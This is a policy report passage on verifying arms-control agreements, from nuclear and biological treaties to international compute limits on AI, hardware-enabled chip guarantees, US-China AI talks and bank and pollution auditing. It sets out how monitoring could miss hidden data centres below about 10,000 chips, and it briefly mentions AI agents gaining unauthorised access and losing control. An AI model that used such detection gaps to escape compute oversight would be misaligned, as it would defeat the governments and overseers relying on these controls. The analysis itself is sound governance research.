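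Inspections under New START continued for longer. The United States and Russia carried out 328 before the pandemic interrupted them in March 2020, and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. In 2022, amid the war in Ukraine, Russia refused to let inspections restart. In February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty, but said it would still respect the treaty's limits.

Without inspections, the United States became less sure that Russia was keeping to New START's limits. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. An excess that small would hardly affect the military balance, but an inspector looking under missile covers might have helped settle whether it occurred. In September 2025, Russia offered to keep to the main limits for another year without verification. President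 Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the treaty expired on February 5, 2026 without a deal. According to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026), no negotiations on a replacement were under way.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 and bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. It allows the same organisms for peaceful purposes such as making vaccines, so whether a tank of anthrax is legal depends on what its owner intends to do with it. The convention has no inspectors, only a small support office that handles its paperwork. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the suspect may have a veto.

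The Soviet Union was one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three official sponsors. At about the time it signed, it began expanding a secret weapons programme under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which grew to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from the plant but couldn't prove it, and some independent scientists found the meat story plausible.

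The programme went on for another decade. Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. Establishing the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak, which had killed dozens of people in a large city, took 15 years. In 1994 Matthew Meselson and colleagues mapped the victims and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on a single day.

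Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent 1995 to 2001 negotiating a protocol that would have required declarations and site visits. The United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that visits would not catch cheats but would put biodefence work and trade secrets at risk. The convention's complaint procedure has rarely been used. Russia used it in 2022 to accuse the United States of running biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, and only Russia and China voted for an investigation.

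### Why an honest country may refuse inspectors

The American objection to biological inspections is an example of a general problem. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that inspection has to reveal enough to prove compliance but not so much that the other side can exploit it, and that sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

In their model, one state may try to arm in secret and another watches. Suppose an attempt costs 1 and has a 10% chance of success in each period. Success would bring a gain of 50, while getting caught would forfeit the rewards of the deal, worth at most 10. (These numbers are illustrative, and ignore the discounting of later payoffs.) If *t* is the chance that the watcher detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded, the first state stays honest when

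(0.1 + 0.9 × *t*) × 10 ≥ 0.1 × 50 − 1

so *t* must be at least one in three. If the chance of success doubles to 20%, *t* must be at least 87.5%. A state that could arm quickly therefore needs much closer watching.

If spies and satellites can detect cheating that often, the two states can make a deal without inspectors. Otherwise they need inspection, and inspectors may learn where the air defences are weak or how to find the country's leader. Above some level of openness, the watching state would do better to attack than to keep the deal. In the first example, an agreement is possible if that level is 60% but not if it is 25%. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspection revealed nothing useful, some level of it would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

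The first of three periods used to test the argument is the one between the world wars. The great powers limited their battleships, which took years to build in open dockyards where spies could count them. They failed to limit armies and aircraft, because factories could switch from civilian planes to bombers and only intrusive inspection would have revealed it. Britain resisted such inspection partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. If France saw this, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

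During the Cold War negotiations over the INF Treaty, the United States first proposed that inspectors be allowed anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept this itself because Soviet officers would have access to its most secret factories. The second round produced permanent monitoring of a single plant, using a sensor that detected whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing how the permitted ones worked. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence. The treaty went through because both sides now had less to lose from inspection.

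Iraq in the 1990s was the worst case of inspections threatening the security of the government being inspected. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to revive them once sanctions ended. The United States wanted proof that the programmes had stopped, but it was also trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The CIA placed people in the UN inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons also guarded Saddam, so inspecting it would have exposed his security arrangements. Most of the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites connected with his security. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

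Coe and Vaynman accept that a third party bound to secrecy could in principle remove the dilemma, but the inspectors in Iraq worked for the United Nations, and that did not keep the CIA out.

Other scholars put more weight on different causes. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had given up its weapons. Coe and Vaynman reply that an American-led survey team did establish this after the invasion, at modest cost. But that team worked in an occupied country, with access that no government still in power would have granted. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that how to check a deal matters only once adversaries are seriously open to one. According to the New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman's 2026 book emphasises that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or by unrest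 can make arms control possible.

Coe and Vaynman's evidence is strongest where the same countries changed their minds about the same weapons, as they did over INF. They state that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of all arming in two centuries. The dilemma arose somewhere in each of those races, but it didn't necessarily cause all of that arming.

### When governments know and don't act

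Better inspection raises the chance of detecting a breach, but not the chance that anyone acts on it. In 1992 IAEA laboratories found that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The agency asked to see two suspicious sites, North Korea refused, and the agency's board referred the case to the Security Council in 1993. The Council only called on North Korea to cooperate. A deal with the United States froze the programme in 1994 but collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, 14 years after the inspectors detected the breach.

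The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that the United States is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and so keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The five years between the INF accusation and the American withdrawal fit this description. But delay can be sensible, because a government that withdraws at once loses whatever restraint the treaty still provides.

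### A penalty that no veto could block

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal tried to settle in advance how Iran would be punished for cheating. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and close monitoring in exchange for relief from sanctions, including those of the Security Council. Because Russia or China might veto new sanctions, the negotiators arranged for the Council to vote on whether to continue the sanctions relief, so that a veto would restore the old sanctions.

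Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, explains snapback, the mechanism for restoring UN sanctions on Iran. Any participating state could notify the Council of what it believed to be a significant breach. The old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them off, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. A separate dispute procedure in the deal could take up to 35 days before the notification. Lifting the sanctions had required an IAEA report that Iran had taken the agreed steps, but restoring them required only one government's belief that someone had broken the deal. Galbraith thought this low bar was justified despite its drawbacks, but recommended higher ones for most future resolutions.

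The first dispute was over who could use snapback. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, and Iran began exceeding the limits a year later. In 2020 the United States tried to use snapback anyway, arguing in a letter published by the United Nations (2020) that the resolution named it as a participant and gave it a fixed right to act. Almost every other Council member disagreed, and the attempt failed.

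Britain, France and Germany used the mechanism on August 28, 2025, less than two months before it expired. Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June, and Iran had since kept inspectors out of them. The Europeans offered a delay if Iran returned to talks with the United States, met its inspection duties and dealt with its stock of highly enriched uranium, but they judged that Iran had not engaged seriously with the offer (Arms Control Association, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). On September 19, a resolution to continue the sanctions relief received only four of the nine votes it needed, so no veto was needed to block it (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). The sanctions returned on September 27.

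The trigger had worked as intended, but the sanctions were harder to enforce. The negotiators of 2015 had protected the decision to reimpose sanctions from a veto, but not the appointment of the people who would oversee them. Russia and China said that the Europeans had skipped the dispute procedure, and that all the sanctions had lapsed with the original resolution in October. They have since blocked the appointment of a chair for the committee that should oversee the sanctions. By September 2026 the committee had not met, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. They also rejected eight candidates for a panel of experts to report on violations. On September 17 they vetoed the panel's renewal, although 11 of the Council's 15 members voted for it, as The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*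 (2026) reports.

The sanctions still bind every UN member, as Britain's ambassador pointed out after the vote. Their economic effect on Iran is hard to measure because Iran had already lost most of the deal's economic benefit when the United States left. The sanctions have not brought the inspectors back. Iran suspended its latest arrangement with the IAEA, and by November 2026 the agency had regained access only to the undamaged power plant at Bushehr.

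The material inspectors can no longer see includes about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains some 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. According to the Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the IAEA reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material. The agency's board had voted 23 to 3 in September to refer Iran to the Security Council, whose sanctions committee cannot meet. It was the first such referral in 20 years.

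Iran defends its refusal to let inspections resume with a version of Coe and Vaynman's argument. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* quotes Iran's complaint that the United States, as a member of the IAEA's board, would learn what inspectors found and could use it for further attacks. Western governments accuse Iran of stonewalling, and an American envoy noted that inspectors have worked in Ukraine throughout the war there, though Ukraine wants them in the country. Iran may have both a bomb programme to hide and a reasonable fear of air strikes, and other governments cannot tell its motive from the refusal alone.

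### What made inspection work

Inspectors have done best with objects that are large, slow to build and hard to confuse with anything civilian, such as battleships and missile silos rather than germ cultures. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) add in *Dual Use Deception* that an agreement is very difficult when military and civilian versions of a technology look alike and are used throughout the economy and the armed forces, because inspectors would have to visit so many sensitive places.

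Generous limits also helped. Coe and Vaynman point out that a country allowed a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one allowed none, because one or two hidden bombs would matter less. Ten hidden warheads would have added less than 1% to the number New START permitted, but they would be far more dangerous in a country that had promised to have none.

Inspectors also need information from outside the inspected country, as the Iraqi convoy shows. A team that gets this information from a rival's spy agencies will look like part of them, so governments have usually given inspectors a narrow question to answer. The cover over the New START warheads and the sensor at the missile factory both let inspectors answer their question without learning much else.

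Some governments want inspectors to succeed. South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, took them apart and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It revealed this history in 1993, opened its old production records and let the IAEA visit sites it had never declared. The agency could then compare how much enriched uranium the country had made with how much it still had. Such cooperation depends on politics, which can change. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s held down spending on large warships for over a decade without inspectors, until Japan and Germany abandoned them.

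## Checking and enforcing AI limits between states

A trained AI model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy, so it is much harder to inspect than a battleship or a missile silo. The chips used to train it are easier to count. Most proposals for an AI agreement between states would therefore track compute much as nuclear safeguards track plutonium and enriched uranium. Each country would declare its chips, inspectors would check the declaration, and a training run above an agreed size would breach the agreement.

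### Chips in the place of plutonium

The comparison works best for the supply of chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors. Three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to the data centre, and that nobody could run a secret factory for such chips today. Large data centres are also conspicuous. A site with 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip researchers use as a unit of computing capacity, draws about 10 megawatts day and night and needs large cooling equipment.

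The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity. The equivalent for AI is a limit on the number of calculations in a training run. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which set such a limit, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. The choice of limit affects how often inspectors have to check. The table shows how long a run would take to reach each limit, assuming that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, roughly 40% of an H100's maximum.

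| Limit on calculations | Site with 10,000 chips | Site with 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ | 8 years | 10 months |

An inspector visiting every two weeks would catch a run of 10²⁵ calculations at the smaller site about halfway through, but the larger site could start and finish a run that size between visits.

The comparison between AI chips and highly enriched uranium is weaker once the chips are in use. Most countries can do without highly enriched uranium because it has few civilian uses. They are unlikely to give up AI chips, which are used to answer customers' questions and run scientific simulations as well as to train new models. Inspectors therefore have to find out what a chip is being used for as well as where it is, just as biological weapons inspectors would have to establish the purpose of a tank of anthrax.

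Unlike plutonium, an AI model can also be stolen without anything going missing, because the thief can copy it. Discovering a banned training run a month late may be useless, because by then the weights could be in a dozen places, and dismantling the data centre wouldn't remove them. The IAEA has also been able to keep its 8-kilogram threshold for plutonium for decades, whereas the compute needed for a given level of AI capability keeps falling as researchers find better training methods.

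### What inspectors would check

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask how the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping an agreement. They assume that a well-resourced government might try to cheat.

The inspectors' first task is to find the chips. They could start at once by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to show that none leave. Alternatively, each chip could prove roughly where it is by exchanging signals with servers around the world, since a quick reply means the chip must be nearby. This would require no visits and might reveal only a chip's general location. But the chip would need a secret key to prove its identity, and manufacturers would probably have to protect that key better than they do now. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for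 secret data centres, partly because developers can increasingly spread one training run across many sites.

Inspectors would then have to confirm that the chips they know about aren't doing a banned run. In a method called compute accounting, a data centre keeps a record of its work and shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. At the speed assumed above, a run of 10²⁵ calculations takes about 7 million chip-hours. A site with 10,000 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year, so it would have to account for about 92% of them. A site with 100,000 chips would have to account for more than 99%. A country with ten million chips would have to account for all but 0.008% of its chip-hours if its data centres could pool their spare time.

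Records are unlikely to be that complete, so it would help to make pooling chips impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and only a slow one to the outside. The slow connection could carry answers to users' questions, but not the far larger quantity of data that chips exchange during training. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to anyone's code, and the equipment would need only minor changes. This looks like one of the better options if governments want an agreement soon.

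Inspectors could check the records by repeating a sample of the work and comparing the results. They would need a data centre that both countries trusted not to leak their methods, which would be very hard to set up.

Countries may also want to test each other's models, for instance to confirm that capabilities are rising slowly. Some existing chips can run a test in a sealed environment, where only code that both sides have approved can run and neither side sees the other's secrets. With further work, this could show that the tested model is the one the developer uses. But existing chips may not withstand attacks by a determined government, and even a perfectly secure test is of little use if it measures the wrong thing.

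Most of the technical methods need years of research, but staff interviews and whistleblower programmes don't, and these could expose almost any kind of breach. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could check many agreements even at short notice, because enough physical access can often make up for missing technology. The difficulty then becomes political rather than technical, since Coe and Vaynman's history of arms control suggests that a government may refuse that much access even if it doesn't intend to cheat.

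### The smallest site inspectors can find

Koopmanschap and Barten test any agreement by whether computing capacity is under control wherever someone has enough of it to break the rule. Inspectors therefore have to prevent violations at the sites they monitor, bring every new chip under monitoring, and find the existing chips they have missed.

Koopmanschap and Barten define a policy's enforcement breaking point as how small the compute needed for a violation can become before the policy stops working. Monitoring known sites may not have a breaking point, because inspectors watch each chip and can cut the power to a whole site if doubts remain. Tracking new chips should also keep working while so few factories make them, and in the worst case governments could halt production. Finding hidden chips has a breaking point at roughly 10,000 H100s, even if nobody is trying to hide them. One program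 for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Smaller sites have cooling equipment that looks like that on ordinary commercial buildings.

Suppose an agreement bans a capability that takes 10²⁵ calculations to reach today, and better methods cut that number by two-thirds each year. The table uses the same chip speed as the earlier example.

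| Years from now | Calculations needed | Site that could do this in about a month | Prospect of finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10,000 chips | Good, unless someone is hiding it |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1,000 chips | Much worse |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 100 chips | Very poor |

In this example, detection fails within two years. Faster chips would make it fail sooner, since the same capacity would fit into a smaller building. Inspectors would also have many more sites to consider. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

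The strictest of the four proposals with a limit would monitor groups of chips as small as 16 H100s. Satellites reliably find only groups at least about 600 times larger, so inspectors would have to depend on honest declarations, sales records and informers. Sales records are quite good. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving something like a million unaccounted for, which is enough for a hundred sites of 10,000 chips.

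They also found that the eight proposals focus more on supervising known sites than on finding unknown ones. The IAEA made the same mistake in Iraq before the Gulf War.

The breaking point of 10,000 chips comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of up to 100,000 chips if a government is actively hiding them. They are more confident that inspectors who tracked all new chips would need to search for hidden ones only once, at the start of the agreement. This is a good reason to track chips now, before any agreement exists, because every untracked chip adds to the later search.

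Neither Koopmanschap and Barten nor Scher and Thiergart examine who would punish a country that inspectors caught breaking the limits. Because the chip supply chain is concentrated, one possible penalty is to cut off the offender's supply of new chips. But the United States already restricts China's access to the best chips, so this penalty would hurt China less than other countries, unless the agreement first gave it better access.

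### A chip that acts as the third party

Rival great powers rarely trust any outsider with as much authority as the bakers' notary has. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose building the notary's role into AI chips. Each chip would sit in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, called the guarantee processor, that could monitor everything going in and out. If anyone tried to open the case, the device would erase the secret key it uses to sign its reports, and it could also disable the chip permanently.

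Suppose an agreement limits training to 10²⁵ calculations, and three groups of chips contribute 2, 3 and 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to a model. Each group produces a signed receipt for its share. The guarantee processors add up the receipts, get a total of 9 × 10²⁴, and send the inspector only a signed statement that the total was below the limit. The inspector doesn't learn the exact total or anything about the training method. This would ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy that has prevented many arms-control agreements. Similar receipts could show that a developer ran the required safety tests during training, or that a set of chips did no AI work in a given month.

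The device could also enforce the limit by stopping any run that exceeded it. It could encrypt any model weights it releases so that only other approved chips could read them, which would help with the problem of copying. A chip that blocks a breach spares governments the need to agree on a punishment, much like the foreclosure guarantees that Patell and Guest consider. But the chip cannot detect a user's intentions, such as whether someone searching for weaknesses in software wants to repair or exploit them.

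Much depends on who can change the chip's rules. Petrie and colleagues describe several possibilities:

- The owner locks its own chips into a rule for a fixed period and can't undo it. Two countries could do this on condition that the other did too. If each promised to renew well before its lock expired, a missed renewal would warn the other.
- A government or other authority issues licences that expire, and a chip without a valid licence can't carry out large training runs.
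- A group of states sets the rules together, and chips accept a change only if enough of those states have signed it.

Chips would also need regular software updates, perhaps every three months, and might stop working without them. If the United States alone held the signing keys, it could shut down Chinese data centres by refusing to sign an update, so China would be foolish to buy the chips. If every member state had to sign, any one of them could block an urgent fix.

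The result of a deadlock would therefore depend on the default, as it did with the Iranian snapback. By default, chips could stop working, keep running under the old rules, or run only a short list of uses that are always allowed. Petrie and colleagues discuss a list covering small groups of chips and particular models that authorities had approved as safe. The list would protect owners from blackmail, but a mistake in it would be hard to correct because nobody could reliably force owners to install a new one.

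Even if no one can tamper with the chips, the power shift problem remains. A country that makes its own chips could still leave the agreement gradually by producing ones without the device. Petrie and colleagues report that an agreement would probably be stable if other countries notice cheating early enough to hold the cheat's chance of winning the race to at most 75%, racing carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning is worth no more than about 1.5 times as much as keeping the existing balance of power. If losing and catastrophe are both worth 0 and keeping the agreement is worth 1, a cheat at those limits can expect 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1, so it gains almost nothing. But if a government thinks winning is worth 3, other countries would have to notice early enough to hold its chance of winning to about 37%.

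Petrie and colleagues expect that a highly secure version would take several years to develop, though some AI chips already have part of the necessary encryption. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could build and test one simpler design in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. The computer scientist David Dalrymple originally proposed that chips enforce the rules without reporting to anyone, but Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, now consider this infeasible for early versions. Governments would still need to keep a register of chips and make occasional visits to look for tampering. They would also have to monitor the factories and take sample chips apart, since a tamper-proof case would do little to reassure a side that suspects the other built in a weakness.

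### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of accidents. They agreed to official talks when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to the South China Morning Post. At a second summit, in Washington in September, they announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes the two governments' announcements, which are brief and almost identical. The quoted passages don't define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports, but the Chinese announcement still calls it AI.

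In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology consultant Paul Triolo says that the US and Chinese governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. He suggests that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computer systems would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face in July would have met Triolo's test but probably not Chan's.

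The hotline that the US and China have proposed might prevent a war, but it can't slow a race because it doesn't restrict what either country builds. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* reports that one government could use it to explain that an autonomous system had done something the other might mistake for an attack. Reporting incidents might also give officials some of the staff and experience they would need to run an inspection system.

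In November, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. An outsider would have no text to judge either government against. On the same trip, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Xi called for cooperation on safety and for keeping AI under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

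Xi's language is closer to what an agreement would need, but China hasn't endorsed pacing either. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry, in rebuking Amodei in September, also called for the "open and inclusive development" of AI. The state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a Cold War playbook for AI. In the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asks what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States was restricting China's access to chips.

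Nobody has a good answer to Lee's question. Scher and Thiergart note that export controls make verification easier because they leave fewer governments with enough chips to matter. But the same controls deepen China's distrust. Just before the Shenzhen summit, the US tightened its chip restrictions and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He says China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

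In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a country that races could lose, provoke a war with a nuclear-armed rival that fears falling behind for good, or lose control of the AI it builds. Trump, by contrast, holds that "whoever wins AI, wins". Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, because they see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They note that much of the talk of a race comes from American technology companies with an interest in it. If they are right, China could hold back without any agreement, but the United States could push it to speed up by racing.

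That conclusion rests mostly on what China says and does in public. As Yoder argued about China in the early 2000s, a weaker country has reason to seem cooperative whatever it plans to do later. An American government would take a large risk by relying on this evidence alone, though it would also take one by racing.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that limits on compute can last, because better methods will eventually let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware. They think joint research on AI safety is more feasible, and would start by bringing more Chinese experts into existing international forums. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing AI safety methods in this way needs no inspectors, since neither the United States nor China wants the other to lose control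 of its AI. But it wouldn't slow AI development in either country, and a government that felt safer might speed up.

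## Examiners and auditors inside companies

A government can send inspectors into its own companies even when it can't send them into a rival's AI laboratories. The United States has done this with banks since the 1860s, and Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent for the embedded evaluators he wants inside AI companies. Even with legal powers that these evaluators lack, bank examiners have sometimes found a serious problem and failed to make the bank fix it.

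### How bank examiners work

Examiners inspect small American banks every 12 to 18 months, but they stay at the largest banks all year. According to The New York Times, about 110 examiners from two federal agencies worked inside JPMorgan Chase in 2012.

Federal law lets examiners look into all of a bank's affairs and question its staff under oath. A bank can't withhold a document from them on the grounds that it is commercially sensitive. A bank can also show them confidential advice from its lawyers without losing the right to keep that advice from everyone else.

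The examiners grade the bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure) on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, and give it an overall grade. The bank is not allowed to publish its grades, partly because news of a bad one could start a run. Even so, a bank with a poor grade pays more for deposit insurance and has trouble getting permission to buy other banks.

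When examiners find a problem, the pressure on the bank can increase in steps:

1. The examiners send the bank a written warning, called a matter requiring attention.
2. If the bank is slow to respond, the agency lowers its grade or has its board sign a private agreement to make repairs.
3. The agency issues a public order that a court will enforce.
4. The authorities fine the bank, ban its executives from the industry or close it.

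A regulator can publicly order a company to limit its growth. In 2018, after Wells Fargo had opened millions of accounts without its customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from increasing its assets until it improved its management and controls. The cap lasted until 2025. A similar order could slow an AI company by capping its compute.

Agencies have a lot of discretion over these steps. Congress took some of it away in 1991 because supervisors had kept many insolvent savings banks open during the 1980s. If a bank's tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets, regulators must now normally close it within 90 days.

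Examiners who spend years at the same bank may come to see things as its staff do. Agencies therefore move the lead examiner of a large bank after about five years, and a senior examiner can't take a job at the bank for a year after leaving the agency. These rules don't prevent every form of capture. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why it had failed to see the financial crisis coming. Beim found that its supervisors deferred too much to the banks and that its staff were afraid to contradict their bosses. Rotation also means that each new examiner has to learn the bank from scratch. The New York Fed planned two examinations of the JPMorgan office that lost more than $6 billion in 2012, but carried out neither. The Federal Reserve's inspector general partly blamed staff turnover and the resulting loss of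 knowledge.

### What closer supervision achieves

The effect of supervision is hard to measure because examiners spend the most time on the banks that worry them, which makes supervision look harmful. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser avoided this problem in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020). The Federal Reserve divides the country into 12 districts, and its staff records show that the largest banks in each district get more attention than their size and risk would predict. A bank may be among the five largest in one district, while a bank of the same size ranks twentieth in another. Hirtle and colleagues matched and compared such banks.

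The banks that got extra attention had less risky loans and less volatile results, and they lost less income in downturns, but they didn't grow more slowly or make lower profits. This is good evidence that extra examiner time is useful, at least when examiners can issue orders, though a district's leading banks might still differ from their matches in ways the data don't record. The result is less encouraging for pacing AI development, since supervision made these banks safer without slowing their growth.

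Who employs the examiners also matters. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) studied banks that state and federal examiners inspect in turn, on a timetable set by law. Both apply the same rules and grading scale, about a year apart. Federal examiners lowered grades almost twice as often as state examiners, who later reversed some of the cuts. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal examiners. More banks failed where state examiners were especially lenient.

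Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that state examiners were lenient in the hope of getting jobs at the banks. State examiners gave more weight to the local economy, and to some extent they had fewer resources. An American AI regulator could be lenient for a similar reason if Washington saw the company being supervised as its best hope of staying ahead of China. Alternating between two agencies would help, because each could notice what the other let pass.

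### Thirty-one warnings at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had full legal powers and had found many of its weaknesses before it collapsed in March 2023. The bank's assets had tripled from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. It had put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Insurance covered only a small part of its deposits. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on March 9 and were trying to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, when regulators closed the bank.

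Seven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published a review of its supervision. The review found that the bank had 31 unresolved warnings, about three times as many as similar banks had. In late 2021 examiners had issued six warnings about how it managed its cash, but still graded its liquidity as satisfactory. In the summer of 2022 they lowered its grade for management and began to draft a private agreement that would require the bank to fix its problems. They were still drafting it when the bank failed.

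Barr's review blamed the bank's managers first, but also criticised supervisors for waiting to gather more evidence when the weaknesses were already clear. Staff said they had come under pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. The admission is more believable because the Federal Reserve was criticising its own work, although Barr also favoured stricter rules and so had an interest in blaming the looser ones introduced before he took office. The automatic rule of 1991 did not help because the bank's official capital ratios left out most of the losses on its bonds and so remained well above the minimum.

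In terms of the earlier calculation, the chance of detecting a problem (*p*) was high, but the chance that the enforcer would act in time (*q*) was low. Silicon Valley Bank also grew so quickly that an agreement that took seven months to prepare came too late, and AI companies can change faster than a bank.

### When the audited company pays the auditor

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The factories used to choose and pay these auditors themselves, as most companies do with the accountants who check their books. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system on 473 factories. They picked about half of them at random for two years of new rules:

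- Each factory got an auditor chosen at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers also had engineers measure pollution at factories under both systems to check the audit reports. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, when 59% actually did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limits. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the firms were responding to their incentives.

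Once the reports became more truthful, factories cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. This modest reduction came mostly from the dirtiest plants. Because Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the new rules together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The factories also had reason to care about the reports, since the regulator could fine them or shut them down.

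More frequent inspections are not always enough to secure compliance. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four researchers doubled the inspection rate at a group of factories in Gujarat, but compliance improved only slightly. They had assigned the extra visits at random, whereas officials using their own judgement were better at finding the extreme polluters, whom the regulator was most willing to punish. Random selection works well for assigning auditors to factories, but using it to decide which factories to inspect wastes inspectors' local knowledge.

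Repeating a fifth of the measurements deters auditors from falsifying them partly because auditors take so many. An engineer has a 20% chance of repeating a single falsified reading, but an 89% chance of repeating at least one if the auditor falsifies ten. An AI evaluator may reach only two or three conclusions that matter, so a second team would have to recheck most of them.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

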